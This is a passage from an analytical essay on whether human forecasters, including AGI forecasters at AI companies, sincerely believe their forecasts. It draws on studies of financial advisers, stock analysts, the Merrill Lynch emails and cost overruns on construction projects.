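The managers' forecasts about housing were mostly implicit in what they sold. Financial advisers make explicit recommendations and also invest their own savings. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compares advisers' recommendations with their own investments in Canada, where many advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell. If an adviser recommends expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect him to put his own savings in something cheaper.

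The 2018 working-paper version uses 1999–2013 records from two firms on almost 500,000 clients and on 3,276 advisers who kept their own portfolios there. Advisers and clients invested in much the same way. On average, clients bought funds that had outperformed 60 per cent of all funds over the previous year, and advisers bought funds that had outperformed 63 per cent. Clients put 1.5 per cent of their money into passive funds, which track an index or follow a fixed plan at low cost, and advisers put in 1.2 per cent. Fees averaged 2.36 per cent a year on the clients' funds and 2.43 per cent on the advisers'.

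After all fees, and counting the commissions that advisers earned on their own purchases, clients trailed a benchmark of similar risk by 3.2 per cent a year and advisers trailed it by 3.0 per cent. The study is known for these net returns of about −3 per cent, but they measure the gap between the investors and the benchmark, so most investors did not lose 3 per cent of their savings each year.

The same kind of comparison can show when people don't follow their own advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research by Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, who found that estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. If the Canadian advisers had been steering clients into funds they privately thought were poor, their own portfolios would probably have looked different from their clients'.

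### When there are no clients left to impress

An adviser might buy a bad fund for himself so that he can tell a client, "I own this one too." In the inequality above, *s* would then be large, and his owning the fund would not be evidence that he thought it was good. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he showed it to them, but nothing stopped him from doing so.

Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. Nearly 90 per cent of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They still tended to buy recent winners, though the funds they bought ranked on average at the 58th percentile of past returns, down from the 63rd. Actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, made up 98.6 per cent of their purchases, down from 99.5. Their total fees fell from 2.47 to 2.33 per cent a year, but only because they moved towards bonds,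 which are cheaper to hold. Compared with other funds of the same type, the funds they chose were as expensive as before.

Once an adviser leaves the industry and has no clients, owning an expensive fund no longer helps him sell anything and only costs him money. Someone who had bought such funds for show would then stop, but these advisers carried on, as someone who believed in the funds would. The figures on past returns and fees come from new purchases, and the advisers traded more after leaving than before, so they hadn't simply forgotten to change their portfolios.

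Further results support the same conclusion. If advisers had been sacrificing their own returns to win clients' trust, those with the most personal savings relative to their clients' assets would have had the strongest reason to stop, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds they bought only for themselves had higher past returns, higher fees and more risk than the funds they bought for clients, a choice that salesmanship can't explain. Some advisers had been clients of the same firms before they became advisers, and their investing habits changed little afterward.

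These are averages, and some advisers may still have cheated. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early draft of the study, acknowledges that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. It also warns that advisers at other firms or in other countries may behave differently.

### Belief without a cause

Acting on a forecast shows that someone believes it, but not why. The advisers' portfolios fit every explanation other than lying. A commission may have led them to believe in the funds, as it did in the advice experiments. People who already believed in active funds may have been drawn to the job. Or the advisers may have made the same mistakes as many ordinary investors, who also chase past winners. The advisers' habits before they started work make the last two explanations more likely than an effect of the job. But the comparison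 covers fewer than 200 people for most habits, and some of them may have picked up their habits as clients of another adviser.

Cheng and colleagues likewise say their tests cannot show what made the mortgage managers unaware of the crash. They also leave open whether anyone could have identified the bubble by reasoning well from what the managers knew. If no one could have, the belief gap, *b* − *u*, would be zero and the managers merely unlucky. The managers' conduct cannot rule this out, because it is evidence about *b* but does not reveal *u*.

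Conduct that doesn't match a forecast is even weaker evidence. In November 2010 the economist Nouriel Roubini predicted that US house prices could fall by another 10 per cent. Fortune reports that little more than a month later he completed the purchase of a $5.5 million Manhattan penthouse. He may have doubted his own forecast, or he may have wanted the penthouse and been able to bear the loss. People often fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold, so a forecaster's failure to act on a forecast doesn't show that the forecaster lied.

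### Company shares and other poor tests

A founder's shares in her own company don't show whether she believes her forecast. Suppose she privately expects AGI in 2045 but persuades investors that it will arrive in 2030. The share price rises now, and she can sell some of her shares long before either date. A founder who sincerely expects AGI in 2030 would hold the same shares. Shares that she couldn't sell until after 2030 would be better evidence, because by then investors would know whether she had been right.

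Employees also have a reason to hold on to their shares, since selling may signal disloyalty or a lack of confidence to bosses and colleagues. In the working-paper version of their study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) give this as their reason for looking at homes rather than company shares. Selling is also ambiguous, because people with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to spread it.

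The table sorts some decisions by how well they separate a believer from a liar.

| Decision | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|
| Turning down money due after the date on which one says the world will end | Yes. A liar would want the money. |
| Buying the funds one used to recommend, after giving up one's clients | Yes. Nobody is left to persuade. |
| Making a large bet on the forecast and keeping quiet about it | Yes, if losing would hurt. |
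| Buying a second home while selling investments that depend on house prices | Across a large group with a control group, yes. For one person, only weakly. |
| Buying the funds one recommends while still advising | Partly. It may reassure clients. |
| Making a small bet and announcing it | Hardly. The publicity may be worth more than the stake. |
| Holding company shares that one can sell at any time | No. They gain value when others believe the forecast. |
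| Spending an employer's money in line with the forecast | No. Others bear most of the loss, and the spending itself persuades people. |
| Staying in a well-paid job | No. The salary arrives whether or not the forecast is right. |

A decision can also rank lower in the table if the person making it expects an audience. The mortgage managers had no reason to think that economists would search the records of their houses. An executive who tells an interviewer that she has stopped saving for retirement because AGI is near has turned a private decision into a public statement, which may earn her more than the savings would have.

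## Second check: does the forecaster tell everyone the same thing?

Many forecasters make no private decision that depends on their forecast, or none that an outsider can find. But most of them give the forecast to several audiences who use it for different purposes. A founder might describe the same technology to investors and to the managers who plan her company's spending. If she tells both groups what she believes, they should hear much the same forecast. If she gives investors an earlier date than she gives the managers, and an early date helps her raise money, she is probably misreporting to the investors.

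An investigator collects the forecasts one person gave different audiences at about the same time, so that a change of mind can't explain any differences. The investigator also works out beforehand what the speaker gains from each audience, and so which audience would hear the more convenient forecast if the speaker were tailoring it. People who address the same audiences but don't share the speaker's stake serve as a control group.

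Call the reports to the two audiences *r*₁ and *r*₂. Because the speaker has only one private belief, *b*, it cancels out when we subtract:

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*r*₁ − *b*) − (*r*₂ − *b*)

The difference between the reports is therefore the difference in how far each departs from what the forecaster believes. Suppose the evidence supports AGI in 2042, but the founder believes 2036 and tells investors 2030 and her managers 2036. The six-year difference between her reports is entirely misreporting. Her belief is also six years too early, but comparing the reports can't reveal that because she brings the same belief to both audiences. The comparison also can't show which audience heard her real belief, or whether either did.

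### One analyst, two products

Stock analysts at banks and brokerage firms tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and they also forecast its earnings per share. Their recommendations are too favourable on average, especially when the analyst's bank has helped the company sell shares. Deliberate flattery could explain this, but so could sincere optimism, since analysts may choose to cover companies they like and a bank may seek business from companies its analyst admires.

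In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, working paper revised in 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar separate these explanations by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. They first show that the two reach different audiences. On the New York Stock Exchange between 1994 and 2002, small traders tended to buy after any new recommendation or earnings forecast, even when the forecast had gone down. Large traders, mostly professionals, discounted the recommendations and followed the direction of the forecasts. An analyst who inflates a recommendation therefore attracts small investors and loses little credibility with large ones, whereas inflating an earnings forecast attracts no additional investors and annoys the professionals. Company managers add to the pressure because they like "buy" ratings but prefer low earnings forecasts that they can beat.

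An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should therefore be optimistic in both share recommendations and earnings forecasts, while a strategic analyst should be optimistic only in the recommendations.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this on American data from 1994 to 2008. They matched recommendations and annual earnings forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. They kept only companies that had recently sold shares, and only analysts whose banks had handled the sale for some of the companies they covered but not others. They measured the optimism of each recommendation or forecast by its distance from the consensus, the average of other analysts' views.

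Malmendier and Shanthikumar score each pair with a "two-tongues metric", which is the optimism of the recommendation minus the optimism of the forecast. They treat any score above zero as strategic. Suppose other analysts on average rate a company 3.5, where 3 means hold, 4 means buy and 5 means strong buy, and expect it to earn $2.10 a share. One analyst rates it 4 and forecasts $2.00. Her recommendation is 0.5 above the consensus. Her forecast is 10 cents below it, which is 0.2 per cent of a $50 share price. Her score is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. If she had forecast $2.35, both her recommendation and her forecast would have been 0.5 above the consensus, and she would have scored zero.

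The table compares analysts whose banks had handled a recent share sale for the company with analysts whose banks had not.

| Measure | Bank handled a share sale | Bank did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were "buy" or "strong buy" | 63% | 54% |
| Average days before changing a "strong buy" | 373 | 334 |
| Average earnings forecast, relative to consensus (% of share price) | −0.46 | −0.28 |
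| Change in the earnings forecast for each extra step of optimism in the recommendation (% of share price) | −0.45 | +0.17 |
| Pairs with a two-tongues score above zero | 57% | 55% |

The fourth row shows the main result. Among analysts without a banking tie, those who recommended a company more strongly than their peers also tended to forecast slightly higher earnings, although that link could be due to chance. Among analysts with a tie, those who recommended the company more strongly tended to forecast lower earnings. Sincere optimism does not easily explain this reversal.

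This evidence is real but weak. The difference between the two groups in the fourth row is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. All the factors in that analysis together explain about 0.3 per cent of the variation in earnings forecasts. Extreme forecasts drive the averages in the third row, since the median forecast in each group was almost identical, at 0.01 per cent of the share price below the consensus. The evidence for the gap in the first row is stronger, but that is the gap sincere optimism could also explain.

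Malmendier and Shanthikumar also conclude that strategic distortion is widespread, because 56 per cent of all pairs score above zero. That claim is harder to accept, because random variation alone would put about half the pairs above zero, and the median score is only 0.02. The cut-off also depends on equating one step on the rating scale with 1 per cent of the share price in earnings. An analyst who is 0.5 above the consensus on the recommendation and 0.3 above it on earnings scores 0.2 and counts as strategic, although she is optimistic about both. In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) used two different measures and found strategic distortion among 44 to 76 per cent of analysts without a banking tie.

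The persistence of an analyst's scores is better evidence. Analysts who scored above zero on a company had a 62 per cent chance of doing so again the next time, against 49 per cent for those who had not. Their scores on one company were much less useful for predicting their scores on another, where the figures were 55 and 51 per cent. When Malmendier and Shanthikumar also counted old recommendations that were still in force, the figures for the same company became 75 and 34 per cent. Part of the wider gap is probably mechanical, because one unchanged "buy" can enter the comparison several times.

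### Saying buy and whispering sell

The American analysts published both products, so anyone could have compared them. An analyst can separate audiences more completely by advising some of them in private. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for this in China, where almost all public recommendations are to buy. In the working-paper version (2022), 95 per cent of the 123,097 recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy" and about 0.1 per cent were "sell" or "strong sell".

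They could not observe private conversations, so they inferred them from an annual competition in which fund managers vote in secret for the best analysts in each industry. For each manager and analyst, they calculated the fraction of the manager's sales in the analyst's industry that came from shares the analyst was publicly recommending. If an analyst recommends companies A and B, and the manager sells equal amounts of B, C and D, the fraction is one third.

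A manager who knows only the analyst's public views and sells what the analyst recommends evidently disagrees with him, and should be less likely to vote for him. If the analyst has privately warned the manager about those shares, the manager should be more likely to vote for him. The data from 2010 to 2016 fit the private warning. Managers at the 75th percentile of this measure were 10 per cent more likely, in relative terms, to make the analyst their first choice than those at the 25th.

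Later share prices support the same conclusion. When an analyst recommended shares that fund managers who supported him were selling, the price rose by 1.24 per cent around the announcement and lost most of the gain over the next 40 trading days. Investors who bought on every positive recommendation earned about 1.5 per cent less over that period than they would have by buying only the shares that those managers were also buying. Managers were also more likely to vote for an analyst after the recommended shares they had sold did badly, which would be odd if they were judging him on his public advice.

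A manager might still reward an analyst who told him nothing, because a fund that wants to sell benefits if a public "buy" raises the price first. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite evidence that fund managers press analysts for favourable ratings on shares their funds hold. Hirshleifer and his co-authors found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately for the companies their supporters traded. This suggests that private knowledge was involved, but doesn't establish what the analysts said.

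A private warning doesn't always expose a lie, either. An analyst may sincerely expect both A and B to rise, recommend both, and tell a favoured client that A is much better. The public then hears something true but incomplete, like Mary's answer about her former boyfriend. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that analysts do this because accurate public advice would quickly move prices and leave their private clients with nothing to trade on.

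### Overconfident and inflating at once

Bosquet, de Goeij and Smedts (2015), in *Analysts' earnings forecasts*, used quarterly earnings forecasts to estimate misjudgement and misreporting together. In their model, described in the working paper *Coexistence and Dynamics of Overconfidence and Strategic Incentives*, the analyst first studies the company, possibly with a bias, and then adjusts her estimate to suit her incentives.

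Suppose public information points to earnings of $1.00 a share and the analyst's own research points to $1.20. If the two are equally reliable, the evidence supports $1.10. An overconfident analyst trusts her own research too much and believes $1.15. She adds three cents to please the company and publishes $1.18. The belief gap is five cents and the misreporting gap is three.

If her research had pointed to 80 cents instead, the evidence would support 90 cents, she would believe 85 and she would publish 88. Overconfidence pushes her belief away from the public information in whichever direction her research points, while deliberate inflation always raises the forecast. With enough forecasts, a researcher can estimate the two effects separately. Bosquet and colleagues found that analysts gave their private information too much weight and also inflated their forecasts.

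The conclusion that the shift is deliberate depends on the model, however. An analyst who sincerely expected every company to do a little better than the evidence suggests would probably produce the same steady upward shift. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that analysts with banking ties make cautious earnings forecasts. This may be partly because Malmendier and Shanthikumar compare each analyst with the consensus. If all analysts inflate their forecasts by three cents, the consensus also rises by three cents, and no analyst looks optimistic by comparison.

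### The Merrill Lynch emails

Private records can show much more directly what a forecaster believed. In April 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails from the internet research group at the bank Merrill Lynch, led by Henry Blodget, one of the best-known analysts of the dot-com boom. According to CNN/Money (2002), Spitzer said that an analyst had called Excite@Home "such a piece of crap" in June 2000, when it had Merrill's second-highest rating. In October 2000 an analyst called InfoSpace "a piece of junk" while it had the top rating. The Los Angeles Times' *Brokers May Face More Suits Amid Probe* reported that InfoSpace was also on Merrill's list of 15 favoured shares.

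Merrill's published reports on GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, were more positive than what Blodget told professional clients, and Merrill had a banking incentive to recommend the company. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaint against Merrill, the firm won a contract to place shares in GoTo's European subsidiary and began covering GoTo in January 2001. The day coverage began, a professional client asked Blodget what was interesting about GoTo apart from the banking fees, and he answered "nothin". On 6 May he told another professional client that the shares had run up too far. On 22 and 23 May, when the price was even higher, Merrill published reports recommending them.

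On 25 May GoTo told Merrill's bankers that it was leaning towards another bank for its next share sale. Within hours, a research analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade of the shares, giving their high price as the reason. Merrill published it on 6 June, the morning GoTo named its new underwriters. The share price had hardly changed between the recommendation and the draft, but Merrill had become less likely to win the business. Blodget's email of 6 May also makes it hard to argue that he realised only on 25 May that the shares were expensive.

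According to Out-Law News, Merrill replied that Spitzer had taken a limited number of emails out of context and that an email is only one piece of a continuing conversation. That objection has some merit, because Merrill's first rating of GoTo was neutral for the coming year and "buy" only for the longer term, so "nothin" contradicts it less than it first appears to. People also tailor emails to their readers. Blodget worried about his group's reputation with professional investors, and a cynical answer may have impressed them. The SEC's complaint also records that the group vetoed banking deals when it could not support a favourable rating, so some of its optimism about clients was probably sincere.

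Other emails are harder to explain as showing off. While working on the first GoTo report, a junior analyst wrote that there was "no reason to own now", and worried that small investors might lose their retirement savings because Merrill did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) reports this and announces that the bank and Blodget had settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

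Records like these seldom reach the public. Spitzer obtained the emails by subpoena during a ten-month investigation, and the brokerage industry had expected, or at least hoped, to settle without their release (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Hirshleifer and colleagues note that the collapse of the shares helped bring the case to the SEC's attention, and that milder cases may escape notice. Even after regulators had investigated the largest Wall Street firms, De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007), in *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior*, could assemble only 50 episodes in which the settlements documented analysts publishing views they did not hold. During those episodes, small investors mostly bought while institutions reduced their holdings. De Franco and colleagues estimate that individuals lost about two and a half times as much as institutions.

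The emails that do surface are therefore an unusual sample, because investigators look where shares have collapsed and publish the most damaging lines. We can't infer much from the absence of such emails when nobody has investigated a forecaster, or judge from a few crude remarks how often a whole profession lies.

### Honest speakers who give different answers

An honest forecaster can give two audiences different dates based on the same belief because they asked different questions. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2029, a 50 per cent chance by 2036 and a 90 per cent chance by 2055. A regulator preparing for emergencies asks how soon it could happen, and she says 2029. An investor asks for the most likely outcome, and she says 2036. A pension fund asks when it can be nearly certain AGI will have arrived, and she says 2055, which is 26 years after the date she gave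 the regulator.

Definitions cause the same trouble. A person who tells engineers that AGI is ten years away and tells journalists that it is three may mean a system that can do any job in the first case and one that passes most professional exams in the second. Conditions can cause it too, if one audience assumes that chip supplies will keep growing and the other doesn't. What AI companies tell investors and the public often differs in these ways. Different people may also write a company's statements. If a lawyer writes the list of risks in a financial filing and the chief executive writes the speech, a gap between them may be a disagreement between two people who are each reporting honestly.

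Two statements that seem to conflict may be answers to different questions. They can be compared only if both can be converted into answers to the same question, such as the probability that a defined system will exist by a given date. Malmendier and Shanthikumar faced this problem because an analyst can honestly expect a poor year and a bright future for the same company. They therefore checked analysts' forecasts of long-term growth. Analysts with banking ties were less optimistic about long-term growth than the others, so expecting a bright future could not explain their more favorable recommendations.

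A control group also helps by showing how much two kinds of statement differ when nobody gains from the difference. But the researcher is paltering if she volunteers 2029 to everyone who might fund her safety work and 2036 to everyone else, knowing that both groups will take the figure they hear as her best guess.

### Liars who give the same answer

This check misses a liar who tells everyone the same thing. If the founder who believes 2036 says 2030 to investors, managers, journalists and regulators, each misreporting gap is minus six years and the difference between them is zero. She has good reason to be consistent when her audiences can compare notes. Differences between an interview and a speech are easy to find online, so the check works best on statements the speaker did not expect anyone to compare.

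The check also fails when every audience rewards the same answer. The comparison could work for American analysts because small investors and professionals wanted different things from them. But a founder may want investors, recruits and customers all to expect AGI soon, in which case telling them all the same thing is no evidence of honesty. An investigator needs at least one audience to whom giving the convenient answer would hurt the forecaster, such as the managers who will hire and spend according to the date they hear.

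An analyst's sincere beliefs can also hide misreporting that varies by audience. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that a positive link between an analyst's recommendations and forecasts does not rule out strategic distortion, so they test only for a negative link. An analyst who thinks a company is excellent may honestly forecast high earnings and then exaggerate in the recommendation, and both will look optimistic.

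People whose stake has shaped their belief also pass the check. The mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005 would presumably have told clients and friends much the same thing about house prices. A forecaster who has learned from cases like Merrill's that investigators can subpoena emails may voice her doubts only in conversation, leaving no record to compare with her public forecast.

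## Third check: timing and the record of errors

A forecaster whose job has shaped her belief acts on that belief and tells everyone the same thing, so she passes both of the earlier checks. Her past statements can help show whether the job influenced her. If she expected AGI in 2045 until the month she joined an AI company, and in 2035 soon afterwards, the job probably contributed to the change. The job was not the source of her 2035 forecast if she had been giving that date since she was a student.

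An investigator therefore looks at forecasts from before the forecaster had a stake, when the stake arrived, and after it ended. New evidence arrives over the same years, so the investigator also needs a control group of people who once held the same view, read the same research and have nothing to gain. Suppose the researcher changed her forecast from 2045 to 2035 between 2019 and 2023, while uninvolved academics who had also said 2045 changed theirs to 2038. New evidence would then explain seven years of her ten-year shift, and only three would need another explanation.

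| Explanation | Before the stake | When the stake arrives | After the stake ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic misreporting | The speaker gives a different forecast. | The public forecast jumps, but private forecasts and decisions don't. | The public forecast goes back, unless a retraction would embarrass the speaker. |
| Motivated belief | The speaker gives a different forecast. | Public and private forecasts move together, perhaps over months. | The forecast lasts for a while and may fade. |
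| Selection | The speaker already gives the forecast. | Nothing changes. | Nothing changes. |

Timing separates selection from the other two explanations, since only under selection the view comes before the stake. It is much less useful for telling a liar from someone who has come to believe what suits her job. Both change their public forecasts when they acquire a stake, and an outsider seldom sees whether their private forecasts changed too.

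The end of a stake gives only limited evidence of whether a forecaster was lying. A liar may stick to an old forecast to save face, and a sincere belief can last after whatever caused it is gone. The debaters still differed the next day, and the Canadian advisers went on buying the same kinds of funds after they left the industry. Many people also keep their shares when they leave a company, so their stake hasn't ended.

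### Stakes that begin before the job

People can shape their forecasts to please an employer they hope to join, even years before they get the job. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* looked for this among analysts who forecast the earnings of banks they might one day work for. Their first forecast of the year for a possible future employer was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic, which left the bank with a target it could beat. They showed no such pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them. Analysts whose forecasts for possible employers were more biased were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

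Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who started out optimistic and turned pessimistic shortly before a company announced its results were less likely to lose their jobs. They think these analysts were trying to please company managers in return for private information. Timing helps to distinguish lying from motivated belief in this case, because analysts could hardly change their sincere beliefs every year on a schedule that suits the company.

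A forecaster who held a view before taking a job may already have had a stake in it. The investigator has to find out when the forecaster could first have hoped to gain from the view, which is why the dates of Amodei's earliest warnings matter.

A change in the law can show when a stake began more precisely than a biography can. The JOBS Act of 2012 let certain American analysts take a larger part in companies' first public share sales, but kept the restrictions on how banks could pay them. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018), in *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process*, found that these analysts' first reports on the companies were more optimistic and less accurate, and moved share prices less. Investors who bought after the reports lost more than 3 per cent by the company's next earnings release. Since the pay rules hadn't changed, involvement in the deals seems to have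 been enough to slant the reports. The timing doesn't show whether the analysts flattered the companies, came to admire them, or were already enthusiastic when the banks sent them to the deals.

### Analysts who go quiet

Selection can affect which forecasts get made as well as who makes them. In 1997 Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who together covered 3,774 companies. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports their finding that analysts start covering a company when they have good news about it and drop it when the news is bad. Newly added companies earned a higher return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) than those the analysts already covered. Dropped companies earned a lower return than those already covered, and companies the analysts had never covered earned the lowest.

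This habit can make forecasts too optimistic as a group even when each one is honest. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share, and five analysts privately expect 80 cents, 90 cents, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20. Their average is right. If the two who expect less than a dollar drop the company, the average of the published forecasts is $1.10. The three remaining analysts have all said what they believe, so none has a misreporting gap. *A Re‐examination of Analyst Under‐reaction* makes the same point about forecasts that are unbiased when analysts issue them but look too optimistic as a group because the pessimists didn't publish.

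Malmendier and Shanthikumar count this kind of self-selection as nonstrategic, along with credulity. That is right for an analyst who covers the companies she admires, but less clearly right for one who withholds a negative view to avoid offending a company's managers, who are possible clients and a source of information. She has said nothing false, but her silence misleads investors much as a true statement chosen to deceive would. McNichols speculated that analysts might pass such views to fund managers by telephone, which resembles what Hirshleifer and colleagues later inferred in China.

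Analysts were also slower to publish bad news than good, with a median interval of 127 days for downgrades and 98 for upgrades. An analyst who waits may be protecting a relationship or hoping that the next news will be better, so the delay is evidence of bias but not of dishonesty.

For AI forecasts, the equivalent would be an employee who comes to doubt an early date and stops giving interviews, or resigns. Journalists who keep calling the company would then hear growing agreement on the early date, even though nobody had changed their mind in favor of it.

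### Careers that reward optimism

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked which analysts got the best jobs, using the earnings forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on individual analysts' pay, so they tracked moves between the ten most prestigious houses, as ranked by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, and all the others. The top houses paid much more, so Hong and Kubik treated a move into one of them as a reward and a move out as a penalty.

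They scored each analyst on accuracy and on optimism over three years. For accuracy, they ranked everyone who covered a given company by the size of their errors, so that analysts were not at a disadvantage for covering companies that were hard to forecast. For optimism, they calculated the share of companies for which the analyst's forecast was above the average of the others. An analyst who was above the average on seven of ten companies scored 70 per cent.

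Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but so did optimism. The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62 per cent more likely than others to move down from a top brokerage house and 52 per cent less likely to move up to one. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90 per cent more likely to move up and 38 per cent less likely to move down. Hong and Kubik found no clear penalty for the most pessimistic tenth.

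The 90 per cent is a relative increase, and moves up were rare. In a typical year about 2.7 per cent of experienced analysts at ordinary houses moved to a top one, and being in the most optimistic tenth added about 2.5 percentage points to that chance. If those rates held for ten years and nobody moved back down, about 41 per cent of the optimists and 24 per cent of the rest would reach a top house. Forecasts from the top houses would then be more optimistic than those of the profession as a whole, even if no analyst had changed her mind.

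Optimism seemed to matter more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own house had sold to the public. This fits the suspicion that houses wanted analysts who would help sell shares, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weaker than for the main result. Accuracy also mattered less in the boom years of 1996–2000 than before.

Hong and Kubik recount a press story about how Merrill Lynch came to hire Henry Blodget. His predecessor, Jonathan Cohen, valued technology companies with formal models and could not go along with his managers' figures. He left, and Merrill hired Blodget, who was happy to follow the managers' projections. If the story is accurate, Merrill got optimistic forecasts by hiring an optimistic analyst. Blodget's later emails suggest that an analyst hired for his enthusiasm can lose it and keep publishing optimistic forecasts,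 so selection and misreporting can occur in the same person.

The study doesn't show whether the optimists believed their forecasts. Some may have inflated them to attract a better employer, as the banking analysts apparently did. Hong and Kubik also point out that an optimistic forecast needs a credible report behind it, so brokerage houses may partly have been rewarding skill at making a good case.

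Employers also select by deciding whom to keep. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs if their forecasts departed from the consensus, even when those forecasts were just as accurate. Junior staff who see this have a reason to stay close to their colleagues' view, and those who depart from it are less likely to still be employed there a few years later.

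### Inferring lies from 258 construction projects

Checking timing requires a dated history of what someone thought, but an investigator who lacks one may still have a record of forecasts and results. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, tried to infer dishonesty from such a record. They studied 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. For each project, they compared the final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation.

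Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects, and the average excess was 28 per cent. It was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

The inference from these figures to lying went by elimination:

1. *Honest technical error.* If planners merely lacked data or good methods, they should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. The imbalance was far too large to be chance. Methods and data had also improved over the decades, but the estimates had not. The size of the error showed no trend with the year of the decision to build, for the 111 projects where that year was known, or with the year of completion, for 246.
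2. *Sincere optimism.* This would explain errors in one direction. But people learn from experience, and the three researchers thought it incredible that a whole profession could go on fooling itself for 70 years.
3. *Incentives.* An approved project brings work to engineers and builders, and money to cities that compete for national grants. Planners who underestimate the cost seldom suffer for it. This would explain both the direction of the errors and the lack of improvement.

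Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that lying was the best explanation. They also had some direct testimony from Martin Wachs's interviews with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on American public transport projects. Many told Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for an elected official who wanted the project to go ahead. But Wachs studied few projects, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl did not claim final proof either, which they said would require questioning a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

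They took projects from wherever they could get data, which is a weakness, though not one that clearly favours their conclusion. They found 343 projects and discarded 85 because the data were poor or incomplete. Managers of badly run projects have reasons to withhold their figures, so the true average overrun may be larger than 28 per cent. Overruns were larger on a set of Swedish roads examined by the national auditor, where such concealment was less likely, than on the roads in the full sample.

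The second step is the weakest, because planners may get little feedback to learn from. A large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to the start of operations, so a planner may see the final bill for only a few projects in a career, long after moving to another post. The experiments on debaters also give reason to doubt that a profession would correct itself while its members keep arguing for their own projects. We would expect seventy years without improvement whether planners were lying or were sincerely optimistic and got slow feedback.

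The 1987 prospectus for Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, shows how hard it is to tell lying from believing. Its directors told investors that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl call the directors' claim deception, because it presented the best possible outcome as the expected one. But a person who plans a project step by step, and imagines each step going well, can arrive at the same number and believe it.

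### The dispute over "error or lie"

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 article's method, analysis and conclusions. They called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that doesn't fit how governments and companies procure large projects. They also say the article blamed overruns on both delusion and deception. Flyvbjerg held that view by 2009, but the 2002 article had rejected optimism as a main cause, so the charge of a false dichotomy is fairer to it than to his later work.

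According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), Peter Love explains overruns less by people's behaviour than by changes in a project's scope, meaning what the builders have to build. For example, the builders of the Blue Line railway in Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after the original plan, so the higher cost was for a different railway from the one first planned.

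The managers of two large Scandinavian projects, the Great Belt link in Denmark and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden, had earlier objected in the same way to figures in *Megaprojects and Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter. They argued that politically approved design changes, such as environmental protection, should not count as overruns, and that the final cost should be compared with the budget set after those changes. For example, if a parliament approves a bridge at $100 million, later adds $20 million of environmental work, and the bridge ends up costing $150 million, the overrun is 50 per cent against the original budget and 25 per cent against the revised one.

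Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors answered Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui in 2018 with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, which insisted on a consistent baseline and traced overruns to bias in human judgement and behaviour, not to changes of scope. The main reason, already given in the 2002 article, was that planners could allow for geological and safety problems because records of earlier projects show roughly what such problems cost, even though nobody can know which ones will affect a particular project. The article also cited evidence that promoters leave out safety and environmental costs at first because a cheap project is easier to approve. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, replied that the data behind the optimism explanation rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking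 “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, alleged statistical errors in the field's research.

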